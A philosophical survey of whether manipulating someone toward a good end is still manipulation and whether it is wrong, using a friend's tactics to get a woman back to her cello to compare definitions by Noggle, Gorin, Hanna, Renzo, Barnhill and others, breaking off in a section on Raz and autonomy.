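# Manipulating people toward genuinely valuable ends

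## What does it mean to manipulate someone toward something valuable?

To manipulate someone is to influence their choice by bypassing their judgment, misleading it or wearing it down, as in guilt trips and emotional blackmail. Manipulation differs from rational persuasion, in which the persuader openly offers what they take to be good reasons, and from coercion, which uses threats to make the alternatives unacceptable.

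Philosophers dispute the definition of manipulation. Until recently, few of them studied it in its own right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). It came up mainly in fields such as medical ethics, where many writers hold that manipulation makes a patient's consent invalid. Two book-length theories, by Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen, appeared within months of each other in 2025. In *Manipulation*, an editorial for the Journal of Practical Ethics, De Marco and Davies announced two special issues in which Noggle and Cohen answer each other and four other philosophers comment.

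Many stock examples of manipulation involve people who want something for themselves, such as a sale or a vote, but people also manipulate others to benefit them. This is called benevolent or paternalistic manipulation. For example, a teacher tells a student that she has a gift for philosophy, without believing it, because he hopes she will work harder. Stokke, in *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, counts this among the standard cases of lying to people for their own good. Such manipulation is philosophically awkward because the most obvious complaint against manipulators, that they harm people, may not apply.

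### Mara and Ilan

Mara played the cello in a quartet for years but has given it up. She now spends her evenings watching short videos. Her friend Ilan thinks she should play again, and he might do several things about it.

He could reason with her, pointing out that she used to come home from rehearsals happy and that the videos seem to leave her flat. He could invent a message saying that her old quartet misses her. He could dwell on what her lessons cost until she feels guiltier than the facts warrant. He could take the cello out of its cupboard and leave it by her chair without a word. He could sulk until she plays. Or he could threaten to tell her employer something that would get her fired.

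Giving reasons is rational persuasion and the threat is coercion. The disagreement is over the tactics in between, and philosophers have approached them with three main accounts of manipulation. On the bypassing account, manipulation goes around a person's reasoning or damages it; Joseph Raz, the philosopher of law, wrote in this vein that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". On the trickery account, the manipulator leads the person into a faulty state of mind, which may be a false belief but may also be a misplaced desire, an emotion out of proportion or attention to the wrong thing. On the pressure account, some manipulation works by imposing costs, such as nagging or bad temper, that fall short of coercion. Applied to Ilan, they give roughly these verdicts:

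| What Ilan does | Bypassing account | Trickery account | Pressure account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives reasons | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Invents the message | Manipulation, unless "bypassing" means skipping thought altogether | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Inflates her guilt | Manipulation, if damage to her reasoning is enough | Manipulation | Only if the guilt works as a cost she must pay for not playing |
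| Leaves the cello out | Manipulation, if she does not notice the influence | Probably not | Not manipulation |
| Sulks | Doubtful, since she sees exactly what he is doing | Not manipulation, if he really is upset | Manipulation |
| Threatens her | Coercion | Coercion | Coercion |

Most of the doubt concerns the bypassing column. If bypassing means producing behavior with no input from deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then Ilan never manipulates Mara, because she always has some thinking left to do before she picks up the bow. If it means any influence that is not rational, then dressing up for a job interview is manipulation. Defenders of the account need a definition between these two.

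The cello by the chair is the hardest of the six cases to classify. Putting it there is a nudge, meaning a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts choices without removing any option or adding real costs. Ilan cannot excuse the nudge just by saying that the cello has to stand somewhere and will have some effect wherever it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation answers a similar defense of nudges with the case of Jones, who is riding a packed subway car to a job interview. He is bound to bump into somebody, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. It does not follow that Ilan manipulates Mara, and there is some reason to doubt that he does, because the cello bears directly on how she might spend the evening and so is hardly the wrong thing to draw her attention to.

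Sulking, at the other end of the range, is hard to distinguish from coercion because it resembles a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of Robert Nozick's influential 1969 analysis, on which one person coerces another if he tries to stop her from doing something by credibly telling her that he will make things worse for her if she does it, and she refrains partly for that reason. If Ilan announces that he will be unbearable until the phone goes away, and Mara puts it away to be spared, he seems to meet every condition. The entry excludes such cases by stipulation, setting aside disapproval, wheedling and emotional manipulation. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver gave a better reason for excluding them in 1992, when they argued that coercion involves incentives so strong that one could not reasonably expect any rational person to resist.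 The threat of losing a job might be that strong, but a friend's bad mood usually isn't, although it could come close in some friendships.

No single account, then, covers both the invented message and the sulking, although most people would call both manipulative. Noggle addresses this puzzle in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) by proposing that every manipulator tries to get someone to make a mistake. On this view, the mistake of a person who gives in to pressure is acting against her own better judgment.

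### What to call it and whether it is wrong

The dispute so far is about which tactics count as manipulation, not whether Ilan does wrong in using them. The literature calls these the identification question and the evaluation question. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, likewise requires a theory of manipulation to settle both what the word means and the moral status of manipulation.

One could settle what manipulation is and whether it is wrong together, by defining it as wrongful influence, in the way that murder is wrongful killing. Few philosophers do, and the definition would be especially unhelpful for benevolent manipulation. Anyone who concluded that Ilan was justified would also have to conclude that he had not manipulated Mara, and the definition would rule out in advance that a good end could ever justify manipulation. In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein defines the term before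 judging the acts it covers. He allows that a manipulative act may be good, as when someone manipulates a spouse to reduce a serious risk to her health.

An act is pro tanto wrong if it is wrong in one respect, which always counts against it but can be outweighed by other considerations. It is prima facie wrong if we should presume it wrong, but the circumstances can cancel that presumption and leave nothing against it. Suppose that Ilan's sulking works, and that playing again does Mara so much good that he was right, on balance, to sulk. If manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, he still had a moral reason to look for another way to get her to play. If it is only prima facie wrong and the circumstances cancelled the presumption, he had no such reason, just as a chess player has no moral reason to avoid setting a trap.

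The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that the presumption against manipulation sometimes disappears entirely, and that where it survives, other considerations can still outweigh the wrong. Much of the debate about benevolent manipulation is over whether the benefit to the person can remove the presumption, outweigh the wrong, or do neither.

### Three kinds of good end

It also matters what Ilan is steering Mara toward. Suppose first that she wants to play. She has been saying so for months, but every evening she picks up her phone instead. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein 2017) describes several people in this position. Edna, a professor, thinks joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but has never got around to it, and she is glad when the university starts enrolling staff automatically. Ted wishes he had never started smoking but is unable to quit until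 the government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler hold that a nudge should leave people better off by their own judgment, and in these cases it plainly does.

Such cases are probably common. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, 70 percent said they did. His question began by saying that many people believe they have one, which may have raised the figure, but even a much lower percentage would mean a great many people.

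Now suppose instead that Mara has thought it over and no longer wants to play music. She likes her evenings as they are. Ilan still believes that her life would go better with the cello in it. He is treating musical achievement as an objective good, something that makes a life go better whether or not the person wants it. Philosophers who accept such goods often hold an objective list theory of well-being, with items like knowledge and friendship on the list.

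This case is harder to defend, because Ilan can no longer say that he is helping Mara do what she wants. Grill (2012) points out in *Paternalism* that interfering with a person for the sake of an end she does not endorse requires both an objectivist theory of the good and a willingness to act on it without her agreement. Someone could accept either without the other. Ilan could also be wrong in more ways. He could misjudge what will get Mara to practice whether she is procrastinating or contented, but if she is contented, he could also be mistaken about what is worth doing with an evening.

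Critics call objective list theories elitist because the theories imply that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys nor wants it. Defenders can reply that an elitist theory may still be true. Or they can retreat to a hybrid theory, on which music benefits Mara only if she enjoys or wants it, but the benefit is more than the pleasure or the satisfied desire. This makes Ilan's task harder. If Mara plays every night and hates it, he has done her no good, so he has to change what she cares about as well as what she does.

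People often come to like what others have steered them into. Sunstein gives the example of Gretchen, who enjoys her high-calorie lunches until her employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, and then chooses salad and enjoys that. In another of his examples, Mary is content with a cheap health plan if she is automatically enrolled in it, but would have been just as content with an expensive one. Sunstein accepts that nobody can use Mary's own judgment to decide which plan to give her, and that somebody has to ask directly which is better for her. The same goes for Mara. If she would have been equally pleased with a pottery class, her pleasure in the cello is some evidence that Ilan did her no harm, but rather weak evidence that he knew what was best for her.

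It is also easy to confuse a goal someone has postponed with a good they don't want. In *Paternalisms and Nudges* (2018), Danny Scoccia argues that Thaler and Sunstein appeal to people's own judgments but fail to take the true preferences of the people they target seriously. A friend can make the same mistake. Mara makes a wistful remark about the quartet, and Ilan becomes convinced that deep down she wants to play.

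Finally, Ilan might be thinking of other people. Perhaps the quartet has promised a concert at a hospital and has no cellist. He is then not manipulating Mara for her own good, and he has to justify it by what the patients need or what Mara owes her old colleagues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives a similar case, in which someone posts pictures of starving infants to get people to donate to Oxfam. The term "benevolent manipulation" excludes such ends and covers only the goals Mara already has and the goods she does not want. Real motives are often mixed, and Ilan may miss hearing her play, but the moral question is clearest if he is acting for her sake alone.

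### A good end and the means to it

Acting for someone's sake in this way is usually paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because one believes it will be good for her. Helmet laws and compulsory pensions can meet these conditions, so paternalism is not limited to manipulation. Ilan's threat meets them, and so does his invented message, since the entry treats lying as a clear case of interference. Reasoned argument normally does not interfere with anyone. The cello by the chair is again an uncertain case. It resembles the entry's example of a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, where it is unclear whether she limits his liberty or autonomy at all. If Mara had asked Ilan to get her playing by whatever trick he liked, the trick would not be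 paternalistic, because she would have consented to it.

Even if Ilan is entirely right about the cello, it does not follow that he may forge a message. A theory of well-being has no direct moral implications by itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* puts it, and one can consistently hold a very demanding view of the good life and a strict ban on interfering in other people's lives. Someone could think that Mara is wasting her evenings and that nobody has the right to trick her into spending them differently. A person who objects to the forged message need not claim that the videos are as good as Bach.

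If we care how Mara's life goes, then a tactic's power to improve it is a reason in favor of the tactic. Grill suggests that effective paternalism therefore looks more like a moral conflict than a plain wrong. But the benefit alone can settle the matter only if the means have no moral weight of their own.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people may reason with someone, and even entreat him, for his own good, but may not compel him or make him suffer "any evil" for refusing. This rule permits Ilan's arguments and forbids his threat. It may also forbid the sulking, if an evening of it counts as an evil, as Mara might well think. But it doesn't settle the case of the forged message, because forging a message is neither entreaty nor compulsion.

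## Is it still manipulation if it leads the person to choose well?

Suppose Ilan is right that Mara has more reason to play the cello this evening than to watch videos, and one of his tactics gets her to play. A defender of Ilan might say that he did not manipulate her, because manipulators lead people to choose badly and Mara chose well. If so, there is no need to ask whether the good end justified manipulating her.

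Whether the defender is right depends on how manipulation is defined. A definition might concern the influence itself and whether Mara can see it. It might instead concern Ilan's intention, or the reasons Mara acts on, which can be poor even when the act is good. Only a few definitions mention the result, although it matters indirectly in some others.

### Influence that the person cannot see

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation in 2019 as hidden influence, which people do not notice and "couldn't easily become aware of". This definition does not depend on the value of the end. If Ilan forges the message, Mara knows that a message moved her, but she cannot easily find out who wrote it or why, so he manipulates her however well she spends the evening. Alan Strudler's earlier account fits the case even better. Strudler thought that someone manipulates a person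 if they change the person's behavior through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. The forged message would fail if Mara knew it was forged.

But a lot of manipulation is out in the open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, which collects these definitions, gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent almost certainly notices the nagging and knows what it is for. If Ilan asks Mara nine times a day whether she has practiced yet, she will also know why. One could reply that hidden influence is only one kind of manipulation, but then the definition gives no guidance about the open kinds, which are common among friends.

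Other philosophers locate the secrecy in the manipulator's intentions. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This fits a swindler better than it fits Ilan. He has to hide the forgery, but he can be open about wanting Mara to play because it would be good for her, and he may have told her so many times.

Gregory Whitfield's 2020 definition also requires obscured intentions. More important here, it requires that the manipulator be trying to get the other person to want or do something other than what he takes her to want already. If Mara has been saying for months that she wants to play, and this standing wish counts as what she already wants, then Ilan cannot manipulate her into playing, even by forging messages. That seems wrong. Someone who learns that a friend tricked her into keeping her own resolution may well be grateful, but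 she would hardly deny that he tricked her.

Robert Goodin's 1980 test avoids this result. Goodin asked whether an interference is deceptive and whether it goes against the presumed will of the person subject to it. Since he asked about the interference, Mara can want to play and still not want her friends to lie to her about it.

### Worse thinking and better choices

If manipulation is any non-rational influence on someone's choice, hidden or not, then it includes the smart clothes people wear to job interviews and much else that seems innocent. Ted may have learned nothing new from the graphic pictures that got him to stop smoking, but it is not obvious that the government manipulated him by printing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds appeals to the Golden Rule, which work largely by getting people to imagine how something would feel.

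Ted knew about the diseases but gave them too little weight, so the pictures may be innocent because they improve his thinking. This explanation is more promising than the idea that they are innocent because they lead smokers to a good decision. That can't be the whole explanation, since the smart clothes are also innocent and do nothing in particular to help the interviewers decide well.

Jason Hanna's 2015 definition allows for this. He defines manipulation, or at least one type of it, as the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". The pictures don't meet this definition as long as they don't frighten smokers far out of proportion to the danger.

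A person can deliberate badly and still choose well, however. When Ilan inflates Mara's guilt about her lessons, she broods on the money, forgets that she likes playing, and takes out the cello. She makes a better choice despite reasoning worse. On Hanna's definition Ilan manipulated her, even though a pleasant evening follows. The cello by the chair probably doesn't count as manipulation on that definition. If it had slipped Mara's mind that she could play, seeing the instrument improves her deliberation by reminding her of a real option.

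The forged message is surprisingly hard to classify under Hanna's definition. The lie gives Mara something that looks like evidence, and she may reason from it faultlessly. It makes her deliberation worse by adding a false premise, but one can doubt whether it is a non-rational means. Anyone who adopts the definition has to say either that false evidence is a non-rational means or that the definition covers only some cases of manipulation.

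### Good reasons in the hands of a manipulator

All these definitions rest on the idea that manipulation and good reasoning are opposed. Gorin (2014) argues against this idea in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, giving counterexamples to each reading of what it might mean to bypass or subvert someone's reason.

He begins with bypassing in the strict sense. In a case he borrows from Alfred Mele, a dean wants an academic called Beth to be more industrious and hires psychologists to brainwash her. They remove the values that held her back and install the ones she needs to be productive. Beth's research may be excellent, but this is still a very clear case of manipulation. Ordinary manipulators, though, have to work with the reasoning their target is already doing.

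So perhaps manipulators subvert reason by preventing it from serving a person's own ends. Gorin replies with the case of a doctor and a severely depressed patient. People respond differently to a treatment if they hear that 90 percent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 percent die, which psychologists call a framing effect. The patient's depression temporarily makes it hard for her to reason her way to the decision that fits her own considered judgments, so the doctor picks the framing that will lead her to it. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her patient but does nothing wrong. A reader who is sure that the doctor acted well may conclude too quickly that it was not manipulation.

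Gorin's boldest claim is that a person can be manipulated even when she does what she has good reason to do, and does it for those reasons. Suppose a schemer plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To win your trust, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments, and criticizes other people when they lie. Then he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. For two months you believed true things on good evidence, and you acted well as a result. But Gorin argues that if you later read the schemer's journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along.

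Gorin's other example is a presidential candidate, Green, who cares only about cutting greenhouse gas emissions. She adopts the popular policies on every other subject, argues well for them and wins. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the correct ones. This example is less clear than the schemer, because most of Green's voters oppose her environmental policies and do not know that these are the reason she is running. They would have wanted to take this into account, so it is debatable how well they chose. The schemer's friend is missing something too, namely the plot, but Gorin answers that the plot gave her no reason to withhold her trust, since the lie was never going to be told.

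If Gorin is right, Ilan could manipulate Mara with the truth. He might tell her, truthfully, that she used to come home from rehearsals happy, but say it only because he has noticed that this sort of remark works on her. He would have said it even if it were false. In a later chapter on paternalistic manipulation (2018), Gorin described manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", whether or not it subverts anyone's rationality.

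A benevolent manipulator fits this description awkwardly. Ilan's goal tracks Mara's reasons quite closely, since he wants her to play because he thinks it would be good for her, and he would give up if he learned that she had injured her wrist. But his method doesn't track her reasons at all, because he would forge the message whether or not the quartet missed her. Gorin is defining a process of influence, so presumably only the method counts. If so, Ilan's concern for Mara doesn't show that he isn't manipulating her.

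Massimo Renzo reached a similar result more directly in 2025. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, in order to make them fall short. For Renzo, people fall short if they fail to do what they have reason to do, or if they do the right thing for the wrong reason. Mara has reasons to play, such as enjoying it. If she plays because she thinks her old friends miss her, she does the right thing for a reason that Ilan made up.

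Renzo's definition therefore explicitly addresses benevolent manipulation, but it is not always clear what makes a reason the wrong one. If someone takes up running to impress a colleague, the person who truthfully told them that the colleague admires runners has not obviously manipulated them. Sulking raises the same difficulty, because if Ilan will be miserable company until Mara plays, she has a real reason to play and responds to it sensibly.

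The encyclopedia raises a further problem for Hanna, Gorin and Renzo. Their definitions are hard to assess until we know which sort of reasons a manipulator interferes with, and philosophers distinguish many sorts, including subjective and objective ones. If Mara is content with her videos, she has no subjective reason to play, so an influence that makes her want to play pulls her away from the reasons she recognizes. But if musical achievement is an objective good, she does have an objective reason to play, and Ilan can describe the same influence as helping her respond to it.

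### Bad reasons and faulty states of mind

Philosophers who treat manipulation as trickery look first at what the manipulator leads the other person to think. Claudia Mills proposed in 1995 that manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons "disguised as good", or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and benevolent manipulators typically offer arguments of this kind. Ilan uses the false premise that the quartet sent a message to support the true conclusion that Mara should play. On Mills's definition, he manipulates her whether or not the conclusion is true.

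Gorin accepts part of this but thinks it needs amending, because a manipulator may not have to supply the bad reason himself. Suppose Mara already believes, wrongly, that the quartet has been unable to replace her. Ilan knows this is false, but he brings up the quartet whenever she has a free evening and lets her draw the conclusion. He tells her nothing false, but he exploits a mistake she had already made, and Gorin's amended version covers this. Gorin also points out a tension in Mills's view. If manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", as she says, and care only whether they work, they should be just as willing to use good reasons when those work better.

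Mills's definition is also limited because manipulators do not always try to persuade. Noggle (1996) makes this objection in *Manipulative Actions* and offers a broader theory. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that one person can adjust in another, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and we should attend to those that are relevant. Desires should fit what the person believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively by trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting, or further away than it already was.

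This explains why the forged message and the inflated guilt both count as manipulation, since one is meant to produce a false belief and the other an unsuitable emotion. Surprisingly for a trickery account, it also covers some sulking. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks on Gretel's turn because he wants Chinese food. He is trying to make his preference more prominent in her mind than it should be, not to change her beliefs, since she already knows what he wants. Ilan acts manipulatively in the same way if he sulks so that his disappointment will weigh more with Mara than he thinks it should.

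For Noggle, whether influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which someone tries to move another person's beliefs, desires or emotions, so the same technique can be manipulative in one case and harmless in another. He retells the story that B. F. Skinner's students paid attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, until they had him lecturing from the hallway. Noggle counts this as manipulation because the students gave Skinner a desire that fitted nothing he believed. But a psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs about what there is reason to do is providing therapy, which belongs to a wider category Noggle calls "non-rational counselling".

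Ilan might instead try conditioning, by being warm and attentive only when Mara goes near the cello. If she thinks she ought to play but keeps wanting her phone, he is moving her desires toward their ideal, so on Noggle's theory he is not manipulating her. If she has decided that she is done with music, he is manipulating her, because he is giving her a desire that conflicts with her beliefs about how to spend her time. This holds even if music is an objective good and her life would go better with it. So the end affects Noggle's verdict about desires only insofar as Mara already accepts it.

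A tactic can also move one lever toward its ideal and another away from it. The forged message gives Mara a false belief, which in turn gives her the desire she thinks she ought to have. Noggle's definition requires only that Ilan try to push a belief, a desire *or* an emotion away from its ideal, so his attempt to give her a false belief seems to be enough.

Gorin briefly objects that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulation, in which the manipulator wants the other person to behave in ways that good reasons support. But Noggle's ideals apply to states of mind, and Ilan can aim at excellent behavior through a false belief. The objection is stronger against cases like the schemer's, in which the friend acquires only true and relevant beliefs.

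In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that students will eat more healthily. Klenk considers this manipulation, though he argues that the manager doesn't want the students to think badly. The manager wants them to eat certain things, and if they choose for poor reasons, that is at most a side effect he accepts. Klenk concludes that manipulation means being careless about whether one's influence reveals reasons to people.

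The side-effect argument does not apply to the forged message, because Mara's false belief is Ilan's means of getting her to play, and his plan fails without it. The cafeteria example supports Klenk better, but only for someone who already agrees that it is manipulation. Noggle could say that the manager is drawing students' attention to something relevant, and so is counselling them by non-rational means.

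### When the definition mentions the person's interests

Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition resembles Noggle's but adds that the person must fall short of the ideals in ways that are "typically not in her self-interest", or that are likely not to be in her interest in the present context. This seems at first to rule out all benevolent manipulation. One might think that if falling for the forged message is good for Mara, Ilan has not manipulated her.

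But the clause contains an "or", so only one half of it has to apply. If false beliefs about who misses us are generally bad for us, Ilan is still manipulating Mara, even if her false belief does her good this once. The definition excludes only faults that are both typically harmless to the person and likely to be harmless in the present case. The student whose teacher insincerely tells her that she has a gift for philosophy may be an example. If slight overconfidence usually helps people, and probably helps her, then on Barnhill's definition the teacher has not manipulated her.

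The number of benevolent tactics that escape the definition in this way depends on how narrowly we describe them. False beliefs are typically bad for people, but those that a knowledgeable friend plants out of kindness may typically be good for them. The forged message fits both descriptions, so without a rule for choosing between them, the definition does not settle whether Ilan manipulates Mara.

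Klenk has a different worry about looking to outcomes. He describes a politician who cares nothing for the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it, because she has found that this wins votes. Klenk thinks she manipulates them, even though the result may be good by both their own standards and objective ones. The worry is even more pressing for benevolent manipulation, because people who disagree about whether Ilan may forge the message mostly agree that playing would be good for Mara. If that were enough to show that he did not manipulate her, we would be settling by definition a moral question that the two sides could still reasonably argue about.

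### Who decides what counts as a fault

All the trickery accounts need a standard for judging whether a belief, reason or emotion is faulty. Noggle considers the influenced person's standard, an objective standard and the influencer's standard, and he chooses the last. Mills's view is similar, since her manipulators know that their reasons are bad. Hanna prefers an objective standard. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent.

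The influencer's standard and the objective one often agree, but not always. Suppose Ilan grew up in a family that considered it a disgrace to waste one's lessons. He sincerely believes that Mara should feel ashamed whenever she looks at the cello, and he makes her feel that way. If that much shame is out of proportion, he manipulates her by the objective standard but not by Noggle's, because he is trying to move her toward the emotion he thinks is right.

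The reverse can also happen. Ilan might think the cost of the lessons trivial and stir up Mara's guilt anyway. Unknown to him, her grandmother sold a piano to pay for them, so a good deal of guilt is warranted. He acts manipulatively by his own standard, but he has not led her into any fault by the objective standard.

Noggle defends his choice by comparing manipulation to lying. Whether someone is lying depends on whether he believes what he says, not on whether it is true. Noggle adds that people cannot follow a rule against manipulation unless they can tell when they are breaking it. They usually know what they consider true or appropriate, but may not know what the other person thinks or what the objective facts are.

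These are good reasons, but Noggle's standard has a serious drawback when the manipulator means well. Benevolent people tend to be sincere, and they can talk themselves into believing that an exaggerated fear is realistic. By Noggle's standard, they are then no longer manipulators. He accepts this even for a racist who stirs up racial fears he shares, saying that the man isn't manipulating anyone, though he may be doing something worse. Noggle also rejects the counterexample of the sincere advertiser, which the philosopher Gillian Brock offered him.

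Part of the disagreement may come from the word "manipulate", since acting manipulatively is not quite the same as successfully manipulating someone. Noggle treats acting manipulatively as basic, and to judge Ilan's conduct it is natural to ask what he thought he was doing. The objective standard is more useful for deciding whether Mara's thinking went wrong because of him. Under either standard, whether Ilan manipulated Mara does not depend on whether playing the cello was the best thing for her to do.

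### Manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake

Noggle later developed these ideas into the Mistake Account, his proposal that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and he defends it in his 2025 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mistake in trickery is a faulty state of mind. In pressure, the mistake is choosing against one's better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia or weakness of will.

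Suppose Mara has decided to rest her sore wrist for the evening. Ilan sulks and makes the evening so unpleasant that she plays, though she still thinks she shouldn't. She has no false beliefs about her wrist or about Ilan. Her mistake is choosing to play, and Ilan manipulates her by getting her to make it.

The theory gives a different answer if Mara's wrist is fine and she thinks she ought to be playing. Ilan's sulking then gets her to do what she judges best. She was weak-willed when she picked up her phone, and is less so now. If manipulative pressure has to work through weakness of will, Ilan has not manipulated her, even though he behaved in the same way. Some people will find this easy to accept, since a man who nags his wife to take the pills she means to take is perhaps only a nuisance. It is harder to accept if one thinks sulking is manipulative because of what the sulker does to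 the other person, whatever she ends up doing.

Ilan's influence may still count as manipulation, because Mara's judgment about what is best may be more specific than it looks. She might think it best to start playing the cello again in her own time, without pressure from anyone. In that case she acts against her judgment when she gives in to him, even though she ends up playing again as she wished.

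Ilan can also induce a mistake that cancels out Mara's mistake of procrastinating. The forged message is the easy case, because it overcomes her weakness of will by giving her a false belief, which she still has when she sits down to play. Ilan's influence worked by inducing a mistake, so he manipulated her. The same is true of an example in the encyclopedia, if we fill in the tactic. Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving wants to stop her. If he frightens her with a made-up story, he manipulates her, even though he helps her keep to her own decision and may well be justified.

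The answer is less clear when the two distortions affect the same state of mind and cancel out completely. Mara might discount everything Ilan says by about half because she knows that he exaggerates. He wants her to know that the quartet would be fairly pleased to see her, which is true, so he tells her that they would be overjoyed. She ends up with an accurate belief, and he seems to have corrected for her discounting without inducing a mistake. Gorin's depressed patient is similar in one way, since the framing offsets the effect of her illness and she makes the decision she would have made in better health.

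One could say that the doctor did not manipulate her patient, because the patient ended up making no mistake, or that she did, because the framing works by making people give the wrong weight to a number, and only luck or skill made this error offset another. Noggle suggests that his account can also be put in terms of tracking reasons, and this favors the second answer. The patient's choice matches her reasons, but the framing would have pushed her the same way if her reasons had been different. But the doctor would then have chosen a different framing, so whether the choice tracks the patient's reasons depends on whether we include the doctor in the process.

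Cohen has challenged several parts of the Mistake Account, including the claim that manipulative pressure operates through weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that claim as unsettled, and an old example from medical ethics shows why one might doubt it. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug the patient medically needs. The patient feels intimidated and is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to keep on good terms with the doctor. Faden, Beauchamp and King classify this as manipulation. But the patient may have judged, all things considered, that good relations with the doctor were worth taking the drug, in which case there was no weakness of will. Noggle could reply that the patient gave the doctor's mood too much weight, as Gretel might with Hansel's.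 This would make it a case of faulty attention, and he would need to show that every such case involves either that fault or weakness of will.

Noggle holds that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, but Cohen also questions whether mistakes are bad in the way that manipulation is. People make mistakes every day without being wronged, whereas finding out that a friend has manipulated you can feel like a violation. Benevolent manipulation makes this problem harder for Noggle's view. Mara's false belief about the quartet does her little harm and some good, so if the forgery were bad only because her mistake was bad, she would have little to complain about. Cohen nonetheless denies, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, that manipulation is inherently wrong.

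### The definitions applied to Ilan

The table below covers the version of Mara who keeps saying that she wants to play but keeps picking up her phone. In this case, playing is the best thing for her to do, each tactic works, and Ilan knows that the message is false and the guilt excessive. The table leaves out his threat and his honest arguments because these definitions agree on them.

| Definition | Invents the message | Inflates her guilt | Leaves the cello out | Sulks | Can the good end change the verdict? |
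|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Manipulation | Only if she cannot easily see what he is doing | Probably not, since she can easily guess why it is there | Not manipulation | No |
| Hanna: non-rational means that worsen deliberation | Manipulation, if a lie is a non-rational means | Manipulation | Not manipulation, if it reminds her of a real option | Only if it clouds her thinking | No, unless her deliberation improves too |
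| Gorin: influence that deliberately fails to track reasons | Manipulation | Manipulation | Depends on whether he cares about showing her a real reason | Probably manipulation | No |
| Renzo: making someone fall short in responding to her reasons | Manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation, if she plays because she enjoys it | Doubtful, since escaping his mood is a real reason | No, because the right act for the wrong reason is enough |
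| Mills: bad reasons disguised as good | Manipulation | Only if the guilt serves as a bad argument | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | No |
| Noggle (1996): moving a state of mind away from its ideal | Manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if he wants his mood to count for more than he thinks it should | Only if he moves her state of mind toward its ideal |
| Barnhill: falling short in ways that are against the person's interests | Manipulation, if such beliefs are typically bad for people | Manipulation, if such guilt is typically bad for people | Not manipulation | Only if giving in to moods is typically bad for people | Yes, if the fault is also typically harmless |
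| Noggle (2025): inducing a mistake | Manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, if she does what she already judges best | For pressure, if she already accepts the end; for trickery, no |

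## Why does Raz treat manipulation, like coercion, as a violation of autonomy?

These definitions do not explain why Mara should mind being tricked into a better evening. A common explanation is that Ilan has interfered with her autonomy. Joseph Raz gives an influential version of it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he treats manipulation and coercion as two ways of taking away a person's independence. Raz was mainly interested in what governments may do to their citizens, and he discusses manipulation only briefly, but what he says applies to friends as well.

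### Part author of a life

For Raz, an autonomous person is "part author of his own life". David Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, stresses the word "part". Circumstances beyond our control shape every life, but a person can still help write the story rather than merely appear in it. Raz applies the word "autonomous" primarily to lives, and whether a life is autonomous depends partly on "the way it became what it is". Two women might each play the cello every night for forty years, but only one of them live autonomously, because the other's family never let her do anything else.

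In *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, Burra (2016) distinguishes having the capacity to live autonomously from actually doing so. Raz thinks the capacity is valuable only because using it is valuable, and he gives it three conditions. A person needs certain mental abilities, such as the ability to reason, to plan and to know herself to some degree. She also needs an adequate range of options and independence, which means that other people do not coerce or manipulate her.

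Raz says most about options, which he illustrates with two imaginary characters. The Man in the Pit isn't autonomous because he can choose only among trivial things, and neither is the Hounded Woman, who has no minor choices because she can think only about how to stay alive. An adequate range therefore includes small choices as well as ones that shape a life, such as friends or a career, and lets people make some use of their bodies, imaginations and minds. It also can't consist of one tolerable option and several ruinous ones. Someone who threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless he obeys leaves him without adequate options, even if he could live well enough without the piano.

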